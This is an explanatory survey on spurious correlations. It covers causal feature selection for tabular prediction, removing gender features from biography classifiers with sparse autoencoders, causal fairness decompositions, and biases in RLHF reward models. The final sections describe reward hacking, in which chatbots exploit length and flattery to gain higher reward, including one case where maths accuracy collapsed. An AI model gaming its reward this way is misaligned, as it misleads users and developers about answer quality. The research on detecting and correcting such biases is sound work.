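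The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. The subsets that did better all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. But the mix of skills differs considerably between the training schools and the new ones, so the training data may have included too few examples of some skills. If so, the assumption that failed is the one about coverage rather than the one about causation.

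Five tasks had features that the researchers classed as effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain every time. For unemployment, the effects include how many hours and weeks someone has recently worked, which would very likely stay informative in any American region and at any level of education. On their own, effects did no better than guessing the most common answer in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

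Automatic methods did not find better causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in one of the six tasks where the researchers could apply it. Of two older discovery algorithms, one identified causes in four of 14 tasks and the other in one. Both older algorithms listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, while Nastl and Hardt, drawing on medical research, treated it as an effect. Methods that learn invariant representations also did not improve on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks that had enough training domains to try them.

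### Why the causal features were not stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these data don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They examined three tasks in which the full set had an especially large advantage. They used Nastl and Hardt's charts of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. This relation changed the most for several causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in a task about who has public health insurance. It hardly changed for many of the non-causal features.

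Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified the causal features or there were unmeasured common causes. A third possibility is that the charts show each feature separately, while the theory applies to all the direct causes together. Suppose schooling and work experience both raise income. If people with more schooling have less experience in one region but not in another, the relation between schooling and income will differ by region, even though schooling and experience each have the same effect in both.

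The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues also criticise them for not checking whether each feature was stable before using it. But someone building a predictor often has no data from the new domain to check against, and checking only the training domains could miss a change that first appears in the new one.

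Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulation in which y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. In the simplest version, there is a single r, a and b equal 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. A model that uses only x then has a mean squared error of 2, whatever the sign of s. A model that uses both has an error of 1 if s stays at 1, but 5 if s changes to −1. The simulation clearly shows that an unstable feature can make predictions worse, but it is weaker evidence about causation, because r appears in the equation that produces y, and on the usual causal reading that would make r a cause too.

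Reddy and colleagues develop the explanation based on unmeasured common causes. Suppose Y = X + 3U, where U is a hidden feature of each state's economy that also lowers X. In one state U is 0 and X averages 2, so Y averages 2. In another U is 2 and X averages 0, so Y averages 6. Within each state Y rises with X, but a model trained on both states without U would learn that Y falls as X rises, an example of Simpson's paradox. A column that reflects U, such as local rents, would let the model distinguish the two kinds of state. This column neither affects Y nor results from it, yet including it makes the relation between the features and Y more stable. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, adding more such columns steadily reduced the error.

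This explanation is plausible, but their evidence that it applies to the real tasks is weak. They estimate how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known, and report values of about 1.9 to 2.1 for seven of eight data sets. The outcomes in these tasks are yes-or-no answers, which carry at most 1 bit of information, so the estimates can't be right. Even correct estimates would not show that hidden common causes were responsible. American states set their own rules for who may receive food stamps, for example, so identical households in different states can have different chances of receiving them. In that case the outcome responds differently to the same causes, which the theory also excludes.

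### The Markov boundary

If the environment does not change, the features to use are instead those in the Markov boundary of Y, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes matter because each effect is a collider. For example, if a road is wet, knowing whether a pipe burst helps predict whether it has rained, since a burst pipe would explain the water. Given the usual assumptions, including faithfulness, the boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant.

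The boundary therefore includes the effects that someone following the advice about direct causes would leave out. Tople and colleagues stress that a predictor built on the boundary can fail when someone intervenes on those effects.

With unlimited data, adding redundant columns to the boundary would do no harm. With limited data, a model can mistake chance patterns in them for real ones. For ordinary linear regression with n records, p columns and noise variance σ², Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, give the expected extra error as

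σ²p / (n − p − 1),

provided that the columns include the boundary. With 1,000 records, this is about 0.04σ² for 40 columns and 0.67σ² for 400.

Wan and colleagues measured how much features outside the boundary add to the error of six prediction methods. They simulated 3,450 tasks, each with 1,000 records and 40 to 1,000 features, so they knew the true boundary. Using only the features in that boundary cut the error by a median of 35 per cent for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. The reduction was 24 per cent for a neural network, and 18 and 12 per cent for TabICL and TabPFN, two models pretrained on many artificial tables. It was only 4 per cent for XGBoost and 2 per cent for LASSO, a linear method that sets many coefficients to zero, because both already leave out many columns.

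In practice nobody knows the true boundary, so Wan and colleagues also tried to recover it from the data with three discovery algorithms. The table shows how often the boundaries recovered by two of them, Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB, gave better predictions than using every column.

| Prediction method | Grow-Shrink, 100 columns | Grow-Shrink, 200 columns | HITON-MB, 100 columns | HITON-MB, 200 columns |
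|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35.4% | 98.9% | 1.7% | 58.0% |
| TabPFN | 39.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| XGBoost | 43.8% | 77.9% | 8.3% | 55.8% |

The third algorithm was too slow for 100 columns, and none of the three could handle more than about 200 within the researchers' computing budget. The recovered boundary won more than half of the tasks in only 7 of the 39 reported combinations of algorithm, prediction method and number of columns. Four of those seven were at 200 columns, so the approach looks more promising for wide tables, if someone can make the algorithms fast enough.

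One reason for the poor results is that adding a redundant column and leaving out a useful one have different effects. A redundant column slightly increases the error from chance patterns, but more data reduce this effect. Leaving out a column that belongs to the boundary loses information about Y that the remaining columns may not contain, and more data can't recover it. HITON-MB found fewer than half of the boundary's features at every table size, although most of the features it selected were correct.

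These results help explain why the full set did so well in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The income data have 23 features and over a million records, so redundant columns do almost no harm, and the best models were often of a kind that ignores them anyway. But Wan and colleagues assume that the same causal graph produces the training and test data, so their experiments don't show whether the boundary transfers to a new environment.

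### Knowing which relations will change

A feature can be reliable without being a cause. In the task of predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, knowing the hospital improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt suggest this is because hospitals serve groups of patients with different risks. Relying on which hospital an X-ray came from had led to errors by the pneumonia detectors in Indiana, because the new domain was a different hospital. In the sepsis task, the domains differ in how long patients have spent in intensive care, so what a model learns about a hospital can still apply.

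A cause can also be unreliable, because its effect can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. They add that social scientists generally don't expect a causal relationship to be the same everywhere.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use both kinds of knowledge. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and will be applied to a population with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new population, so the model should not use it. If the other symptom arises from the disease in the same way in both populations, the model can safely use it and will be more accurate than one restricted to the causes.

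More generally, suppose there are no hidden common causes and the way Y responds to its causes stays the same. An analyst who knows the graph and which mechanisms will change should then drop only the direct effects of Y whose own mechanisms change, along with everything those effects influence. Researchers call the remaining features the stable blanket. The analyst keeps every feature if none of the direct effects' mechanisms change, and loses all of Y's effects if they all change.

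Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of data from the old population can show whether the second symptom is safe to use for prediction in a new one. An analyst can compare populations already observed, but the next one may differ from them in a new way. Someone has to know, for instance, whether doctors there treat the symptom earlier or measure it with different equipment.

A small number of labelled cases from the new population can partly replace this knowledge. Suppose causal reasoning has narrowed the choice to M sets of features, and the best has an average error at least Δ lower than the others in the new population. For linear regression with plenty of old data and a limited change in the features, Kostin and colleagues prove that their method can benefit from the best set with a number of new cases proportional to log(M)/Δ, and that no method can do substantially better.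 Picking the set that scores best on the new cases can require a number proportional to 1/Δ², which is far larger when Δ is small. Larger changes between populations tend to make the candidates differ more, so the analyst needs fewer new cases. When the candidates are almost equally good, a small sample can't reliably identify the best one, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

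## Gender in occupation biographies: choosing which features a task should use

In the tables of records, everyone agreed on what the model should predict, such as diabetes or a high income. In the next case, the training data don't determine whether the model should predict occupation or gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on biographies from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's occupation and gender. They used only male professors, labeled 0, and female nurses, labeled 1, so telling professors from nurses and telling men from women both give the right answer for every training example.

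No statistic from these examples can favour either rule, because gender and occupation are perfectly correlated in them. Splitting the data into environments wouldn't help, since the correlation would be perfect in each one. A causal graph wouldn't help either. Gender plausibly influences which occupation people enter, and both affect what a biography contains, but someone who knew this still wouldn't know whether the classifier was meant to report gender or occupation.

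### Which rule the classifier learned

The researchers tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. For half of these people the two rules agree, and for the other half exactly one of them is right. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on the first half, and d the share of the second half for which it follows occupation. Then

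accuracy for occupation = (a + d)/2, and accuracy for gender = (a + 1 − d)/2.

The answers of a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, matched occupation 61.9 per cent of the time and gender 87.4 per cent of the time. These scores imply that it was right about occupation in about 99 per cent of cases where the two rules agreed, but only about 25 per cent where they conflicted, because it followed gender in the rest. The 2025 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* adds a classifier built on Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, which followed gender in about 64 per cent of the conflicting cases.

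### Removing features by hand

Marks and colleagues wanted to correct the classifier without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Their method, SHIFT, lets a person inspect the features the classifier uses and remove those that seem irrelevant to the task.

Single neurons are hard to inspect because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's internal activity x as

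x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x),

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the text activates it, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any one text, and people can often recognise what a direction responds to. In this section, "internal feature" means one of these directions.

To find out which internal features matter, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's error m would change if they switched each one off:

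m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x).

This is an intervention in the sense of the earlier sections, carried out inside the network. Running a separate experiment for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the effects from the network's gradients. They found 67 influential features in the Pythia classifier and 46 in the Gemma one.

For each feature, a person looked at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. This person judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero, then retrained the classifier's last layer on the same male professors and female nurses. The table gives accuracies on the balanced set, where 50 per cent for gender is no better than guessing. "Worst group" is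 the lowest accuracy for occupation among the four groups.

| Classifier | Occupation: Pythia | Occupation: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| "Irrelevant" features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
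| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Removing features at first lowered the Gemma classifier's accuracy to about 78 per cent, by the formulas above, even on people for whom the two rules agree. Retraining fixed this, although the training data were as ambiguous as before, because with most of the information about gender gone, occupation was the only rule that still fitted the data well.

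The interventions show which internal features causally affect the classifier's predictions, but not which ones it should use. That judgement came from the person, who knew that the task was to recognise occupations and that "she" is not part of a nurse's job. Removing the same number of random features made almost no difference, so the improvement depended on this judgement. Marks and colleagues argue that a signal is a problem when nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. They acknowledge that people may describe the same feature differently, and that the description may depend on the task.

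### How much the method adds

The biographies turned out to be an easy test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts. A classifier that read an early layer of Pythia then predicted occupation with 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, overall accuracy was only 86.5 per cent.

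The post also reports that most of the effect came from the 10 removed features closest to the input words. Removing these alone gave 85.6 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for all 55. SHIFT may therefore have been an elaborate way of deleting gendered words, and the experiment can't show whether it would work for a concept that no short list of words captures. One reply accepts this criticism but points out that deleting words requires knowing about the correlation in advance, while inspecting internal features might reveal one that nobody had noticed. This experiment can't test that advantage either, because the researchers created the correlation themselves.

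Other researchers have improved parts of the method. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used an autoencoder specialised for the subject and raised the worst-group accuracy on Pythia from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent without retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the interventions with a regression that selects internal features correlated with the label. On Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, this gave 96.9 per cent accuracy for occupation after retraining, compared with 96.0 per cent for SHIFT, in about an eighth of the computing time. Two simpler baselines reached about 95 per cent. A person still had to read the selected features to pick out those related to gender. On this task, at least, that reading seems to matter more than whether the features were found through interventions or correlations.

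*SAEBench* (2025) includes the task in a set of standard tests for autoencoders. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

For the Pythia classifier, the score is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. All three accuracies are for predicting occupation, so whoever computes the score has already chosen occupation as the label the classifier should predict.

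### Making gender the target

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each internal feature was related to gender and to particular occupations. For Pythia they removed features related to gender, as before, but for Gemma they made the opposite choice and removed features related to occupation, so that the classifier would recognise gender. They also added a second pair of occupations, architects and journalists. The table gives their best results with any autoencoder.

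| Classifier | Features removed | Accuracy for gender, before and after | Accuracy for occupation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, professors and nurses | Gender | 77%, 52% | 72%, 91% |
| Pythia, architects and journalists | Gender | 86%, 53% | 63%, 88% |
| Gemma, professors and nurses | Occupation | 64%, 83% | 86%, 65% |
| Gemma, architects and journalists | Occupation | 69%, 94% | 80%, 55% |

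In the Gemma rows, "she" is the relevant feature and a word such as "hospital" is the spurious one. This choice is reasonable. For example, a historian counting the women in thousands of old biographies with no record of gender would not want a program that classed every nurse as a woman.

Karvonen and colleagues reversed the target because their Gemma classifier already relied mostly on occupation, so removing gender would have improved it little. Marks and colleagues' Gemma classifier had relied mostly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that how much a classifier relied on each feature depended on settings such as the batch size, the number of examples the training program processes before each adjustment. With large batches, their classifier's accuracy for gender was below 55 per cent. Therefore, when two rules fit the data equally well, settings unrelated to either can affect which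 one a classifier learns.

### Birds and blond hair

Two popular image collections involve similar choices, which most researchers who use them accept without question. One is Waterbirds, the collection Kaur and colleagues used, in which birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Bell and Wang point out that its designers assumed the background was irrelevant to whether a bird is a waterbird.

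Ignoring the background is sensible for a program that should recognise a duck wherever it is. But a birdwatcher may reasonably use the habitat as evidence, because the kind of bird affects where it lives. Suppose 90 per cent of waterbird photos and 10 per cent of land bird photos show the bird on water, and the two kinds are equally common. If a bird on water is too blurred to identify, the probability that it is a waterbird is 0.9. The habitat is useful here for the same reason that a hospital's pneumonia rate can be useful to a doctor. Programs that use it will score worse on a test with waterbirds pasted onto land.

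The other collection, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. Women appear in 95 per cent of its images of people with blond hair, and programs trained to recognise blond hair tend to use gender as well. The hair is visible in the picture, so a program that can detect it reliably does not need to use gender, and one that relies on gender will tend to miss blond men. According to Bell and Wang, researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, even though the correlation is unlikely to do much harm in this case. If the task were to recognise women instead, blond hair would be the shortcut.

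*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) warns that benchmarks like these may rely on ideas of spuriousness that suit only some contexts. It also sets requirements for such benchmarks and finds that MultiNLI does not meet them. MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which "not" indicates contradiction, was built for another purpose.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

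Bell and Wang surveyed what machine learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and discarded irrelevant and low-quality results. They then added 16 papers from bibliographies, for a total of 287. Few of the papers define the term formally, so Bell and Wang classified each by the reasons in it for objecting to a correlation. A paper could have several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

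| Reason | Share of papers | A model should use only correlations that... | What the reason leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 44% | hold in new data | Which new data |
| Relevance | 36% | are relevant to the task | What the task is |
| Harmfulness | 28% | do no social or ethical harm | What counts as harm |
| Human-likeness | 18% | a person would use | Which people, and whether to copy their mistakes |
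| Causal definition | 4% | are causal | Which causal effect matters |

The birth-weight and admissions examples show why the last entry in the right-hand column belongs there, although it is not from the survey. The search terms would have missed papers that call the same problem "confounding", so the 4 per cent figure (12 papers) probably understates how many researchers think about it causally.

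These reasons can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of a program that detects abusive comments. Some minority groups receive a lot of abuse online, so a comment that mentions one of them is more likely to be abusive, and this will probably hold in new data too. Suppose 30 per cent of comments that mention a certain group are abusive, against 5 per cent of other comments, and that an ambiguous phrase is three times as common in abusive comments as in innocent ones. A comment with this phrase is then abusive with probability 0.56 if it mentions the group and 0.14 if it doesn't. A filter that removes comments above 0.5 would remove all those that combine the phrase with a mention of the group, although 44 per cent of them are innocent, and leave the rest. A mention of the group is a feature that is likely to generalize, but using it harms people who are only talking about the group, many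 of whom may belong to it.

### Whether spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". They argue that it is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user expects. They are right about the data, since Simon's two examples already showed that identical correlations can have different causes.

Causes are not a property of the data, but nobody's expectations can change them, so not everything outside the data is a matter of expectation. Bell and Wang give the example of the correlation between the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Holding back the tide would not darken the sky. There are also right and wrong answers to whether repainting a background changes the species of a bird, and whether a correlation will hold in next year's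 data.

It seems more accurate to call a correlation spurious for a particular use. People choose the use, and the facts determine whether the correlation serves it. A doctor who asks which pneumonia patients can safely go home has chosen a use, and for that use it is false that asthma makes a patient safer. Bell and Wang partly agree, since they say each of the four reasons must be clearly specified before anyone can apply it.

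The biographies are unusual because little of the disagreement could be about facts. Two people could agree about every cause and every future biography and still disagree about whether the classifier should report gender or occupation. A causal definition of spurious correlation wouldn't settle the question. If gender influences which jobs people take, its correlation with occupation is partly causal, but an employer may still have good reason to want a program that ignores gender. This may be one reason so few of the papers in the survey rely on the causal definition.

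### Splitting an association into paths

Research on fairness shows more precisely where the facts end and the choice begins. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, define the spurious part of an association as the difference between observing X and setting it:

S(x) = P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)).

The difference in outcomes between two groups, x₁ and x₀, is then the sum of a causal part and a spurious part:

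P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀) = [P(y | do(x₁)) − P(y | do(x₀))] + [S(x₁) − S(x₀)].

The causal part consists of a direct effect and an indirect effect through mediators. Plecko and Bareinboim show how to attribute a share of the spurious part to each confounder.

In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of people from two ethnic groups, A and B, apply to a lender for loans. Employers favour A, so 60 per cent of its members have steady jobs, compared with 40 per cent of B. Because of where and when each group settled in the country, 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B live in a prosperous district, and 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B are over 40 years old. An applicant's chance of approval starts at 30 per cent. The lender adds 5 percentage points for belonging to A, 30 for a steady job, 20 for living in the prosperous district and 10 for being over 40. It approves 73 per cent of A and 52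 per cent of B, a gap of 21 points.

| Part of the gap | Path | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Group → approval | 5 |
| Indirect | Group → job → approval | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Spurious, through district | Group ← history → district → approval | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Spurious, through age | Group ← history → age → approval | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

If someone set every applicant's group to A without changing their district or age, the lender would approve 68 per cent. If they set every group to B, it would approve 57 per cent, so the causal part is 11 points. S is 73 − 68 = 5 points for A and 52 − 57 = −5 points for B, so the spurious part is 10 points.

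The split depends on the causal graph as well as the figures. If A's members live in the prosperous district because landlords there turn B's members away, then group affects district, and those 8 points are indirect instead of spurious, even though the approval records would be the same. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a survey of the limits of fairness requirements, warns that the more finely someone divides an association, the less likely observational data alone can provide the answer. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that an analyst can compute each confounder's share if there are no hidden common causes and the analyst takes the confounders in causal order.

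### Deciding which paths are acceptable

Even with a complete and correct graph, the lender can't determine from the graph alone which of the 21 points are unfair. The direct effect is causal, yet most people would object to it first. The spurious part can also be harmful, as in redlining, one of Plecko and Bareinboim's examples. Lenders reject applicants because of where they live and so exclude certain minorities, even if group membership itself has no effect on the decision.

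American employment law allows several answers to the question of which features a task should use. *Mind the Gap* (2024) relates two doctrines under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to causal paths. Disparate treatment, read causally, forbids a direct effect of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact is broader and may forbid any path that produces a large gap between groups, unless the decision-maker can show "business necessity", meaning that the variable is relevant enough to the business to justify its use. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this exception into a rule. Someone lists the paths that business necessity allows, and the effect along every other path must be zero.

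One variable can be acceptable to use when another with the same position in the graph is not. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) discusses a case in which using one confounder counts as discriminatory and using another doesn't. If the lender had to remove only the direct effect, a gap of 16 points would remain. If it also had to stop using the district, but could still consider jobs and age, the gap would be 8 points. If no path were acceptable, the gap would have to be zero. All three policies are consistent with the same graph and records, so choosing between them requires a view about what lenders owe applicants.

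The same question arises if a company uses such a classifier to decide who sees which job advertisement. Real biographies are less extreme than the training set, but most nurses are women, so a classifier could still gain accuracy by using gender. In another reply to the post on SHIFT, a commenter objects to calling the removal of gender "de-biasing". The commenter argues that data that reflect reality are not biased, and that people who don't want to act on a fact should take care not to, instead of making the model unable to recognise it. The objection doesn't apply to the training set, which contained no male nurses, but it does apply to removing gender from models in general. A model that can't recognise gender can't be used to check whether its advertisements reach women and men equally.

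It may be possible to remove a model's stereotypes about demographic groups without weakening its ability to recognise those groups. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried this by switching off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B. Switching off features chosen by their estimated effect on the model's output reduced stereotypes that link professions with race and gender, and the model still recognised demographic groups from names as well as before. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

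## Length and flattery in reward models: deciding what human preferences are about

Marks and colleagues could remove gender from their classifier because they already knew its task was to recognise occupations. Chatbot developers can rarely define a good answer so simply. They ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and train a network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

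A reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so any feature that predicts the choices can raise the score. People tend to choose answers that are long or agree with the user, and a chatbot can learn to exploit this, which researchers call reward hacking. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case in which a language model solved 53.3 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems before training with one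 reward model and 24.9 per cent afterwards.

### Two explanations for a preference for long answers

Suppose people compare long answers with short ones and choose the long one 70 per cent of the time. One possible graph is length ← thoroughness → approval, in which thorough answers need more words and people like them for being thorough. Another is length → approval, in which the extra words are only repetition, but people take length as a sign of effort. The comparisons fit both graphs equally well. Either way, a reward model learns to score the long answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

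| Comparison | If thoroughness causes both | If length sways the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer chosen over short answer | 70% | 70% |
| Padded copy chosen over the original | 50% | 70% |
| Thorough answer chosen over a thin one of equal length | 70% | 50% |

Suppose a developer subtracts 0.85 from the score of every long answer. Under the second graph this helps, because padding no longer raises the chatbot's score. Under the first graph, a thorough answer now scores no higher than a thin one, so training no longer favors the answers people preferred.

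Leaving the score alone is also risky under the first graph. If the reward model has learned to measure length instead of thoroughness, the chatbot can raise its score by padding thin answers, and length then stops being a good sign of thoroughness.

Both explanations may be partly true. An experimenter could find out by padding some answers without adding content and asking people to compare them with the originals. If people chose the padded copy 60 per cent of the time, length alone would account for about 0.41, and the developer should subtract that instead of 0.85.

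The usual vocabulary also fits the second graph poorly. Yang and colleagues describe spurious features as "not causally related to human labels". But if length sways the raters, it is a cause of their labels, and a reward model restricted to the causes of those labels would still use it. Researchers in this area often call a quality "causal" when they mean that people ought to judge answers by it, which is a decision about the task.

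### Listing the biases

The most direct way to make that decision is to name a bias and test for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard benchmark. They tested for length bias with school maths problems, because a correct solution can be lengthened and stay correct. They paired incorrect solutions (184 words on average) with correct ones that were either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases.

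The oldest model picked correct solutions no more often than chance when they were concise, but usually picked them when they were verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias, often scoring a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Adding a length penalty to one of these models would probably make it worse.

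Their own correction works inside the network, much like the removal of gender features from the biography classifier. They average the internal activity for verbose solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to a direction p of length 1. They then replace the activity h for each new answer with

h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. In the oldest model, this reduced the correlation between length and score on varied prompts from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, which is the right direction for a model that penalised verbosity. The correction cost little accuracy. The five models' average on the benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and when they picked the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

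The same technique reduced a bias against hedging. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. The technique also reduced three models' preference for answers in particular positions in a list. But the right strength of correction varied. In a related test of stated confidence, completely removing the relevant directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

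Flattery was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a user's suggested answer. The table shows how often each model then favoured the user's answer when it was wrong (ideally 0 per cent) and when it was right (ideally 100 per cent).

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
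| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Removing a single direction could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. Whether agreement is appropriate depends on the rest of the text, as with the word "not" in the sentence pairs. A reward model that ignored agreement entirely would also ignore a reason to favour some correct answers.

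Fein and colleagues also found that each reward model's scores correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing, a bias few developers would have thought to list. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Removing one direction is unlikely to fix this, because style is mixed up with content.

### Splitting the representation

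Several methods are designed to work without a list. Yang and colleagues' CausalRM divides the network's internal summary of a prompt and answer into two parts, called causal and non-causal, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training also adjusts the summary to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original summary, and a penalty discourages unnecessary information in the causal part.

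During training, "non-causal" therefore means "of no use for predicting people's choices". If people choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so these requirements tend to put it in the part labelled causal. The method receives no information about whether people should choose longer answers.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the chosen answers in a set of dialogues and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a training pair has the phrase, that answer is the chosen one 94 per cent of the time. In the test data, 30 per cent of chosen answers and 30 per cent of rejected ones had the phrase. An ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2 per cent, 11.4 points lower than after training without the phrase. CausalRM's was 70.6 per cent, a loss of 1.7 points.

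The rule for the non-causal part can't easily explain this success, since the phrase predicted people's choices very well. The penalty on information may explain some of it, because an earlier method based on such a penalty lost only 4.0 points. The test also provides little evidence about flattery in the sense of agreeing with a mistaken user, because the phrase expresses no opinion.

CausalRM's average score for maths solutions hardly changed with their length, while the other reward models scored longer solutions lower. This insensitivity to length is probably desirable in mathematics, where a correct solution can be short, but for open questions it could mean that the model doesn't reward thoroughness. Training with CausalRM raised accuracy on school maths problems from 80.4 to 91.8 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent after training with an ordinary reward model.

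### Recovering the prompt from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets its causal knowledge from the assumption that a good answer reflects what the prompt asked for, while padding and flattery are unrelated to the prompt. If so, it should be possible to work out the prompt from the useful part of an answer.

They trained a decoder to do this, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The four answers share a purpose but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the purpose. Let x be a numerical representation of the prompt and x̂ the decoder's guess. The error is

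s = ‖x̂ − x‖²,

and a low value means that the answer makes the prompt easy to recover. Lu and colleagues add the difference in error between the chosen and rejected answers to the usual training formula. In theory, the resulting reward model gives each answer the score it would otherwise have had, minus a constant times s.

In 87.7 per cent of 300 test cases, the decoder recovered the prompt with lower error from an answer that people had chosen than from a longer or more flattering rewrite of it. But it did no better than guessing (48.7 per cent) at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error adds information the preference data lack. The result also shows that recovering the prompt doesn't by itself measure quality, and they acknowledge that an answer can be on topic but false.

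The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher.

| Category | Smaller model: ordinary | Smaller model: with error term | Larger model: ordinary | Larger model: with error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.93% | 96.37% | 94.69% |
| Difficult chat | 54.82% | 58.99% | 63.37% | 68.86% |
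| Safety | 83.24% | 79.05% | 89.73% | 88.24% |
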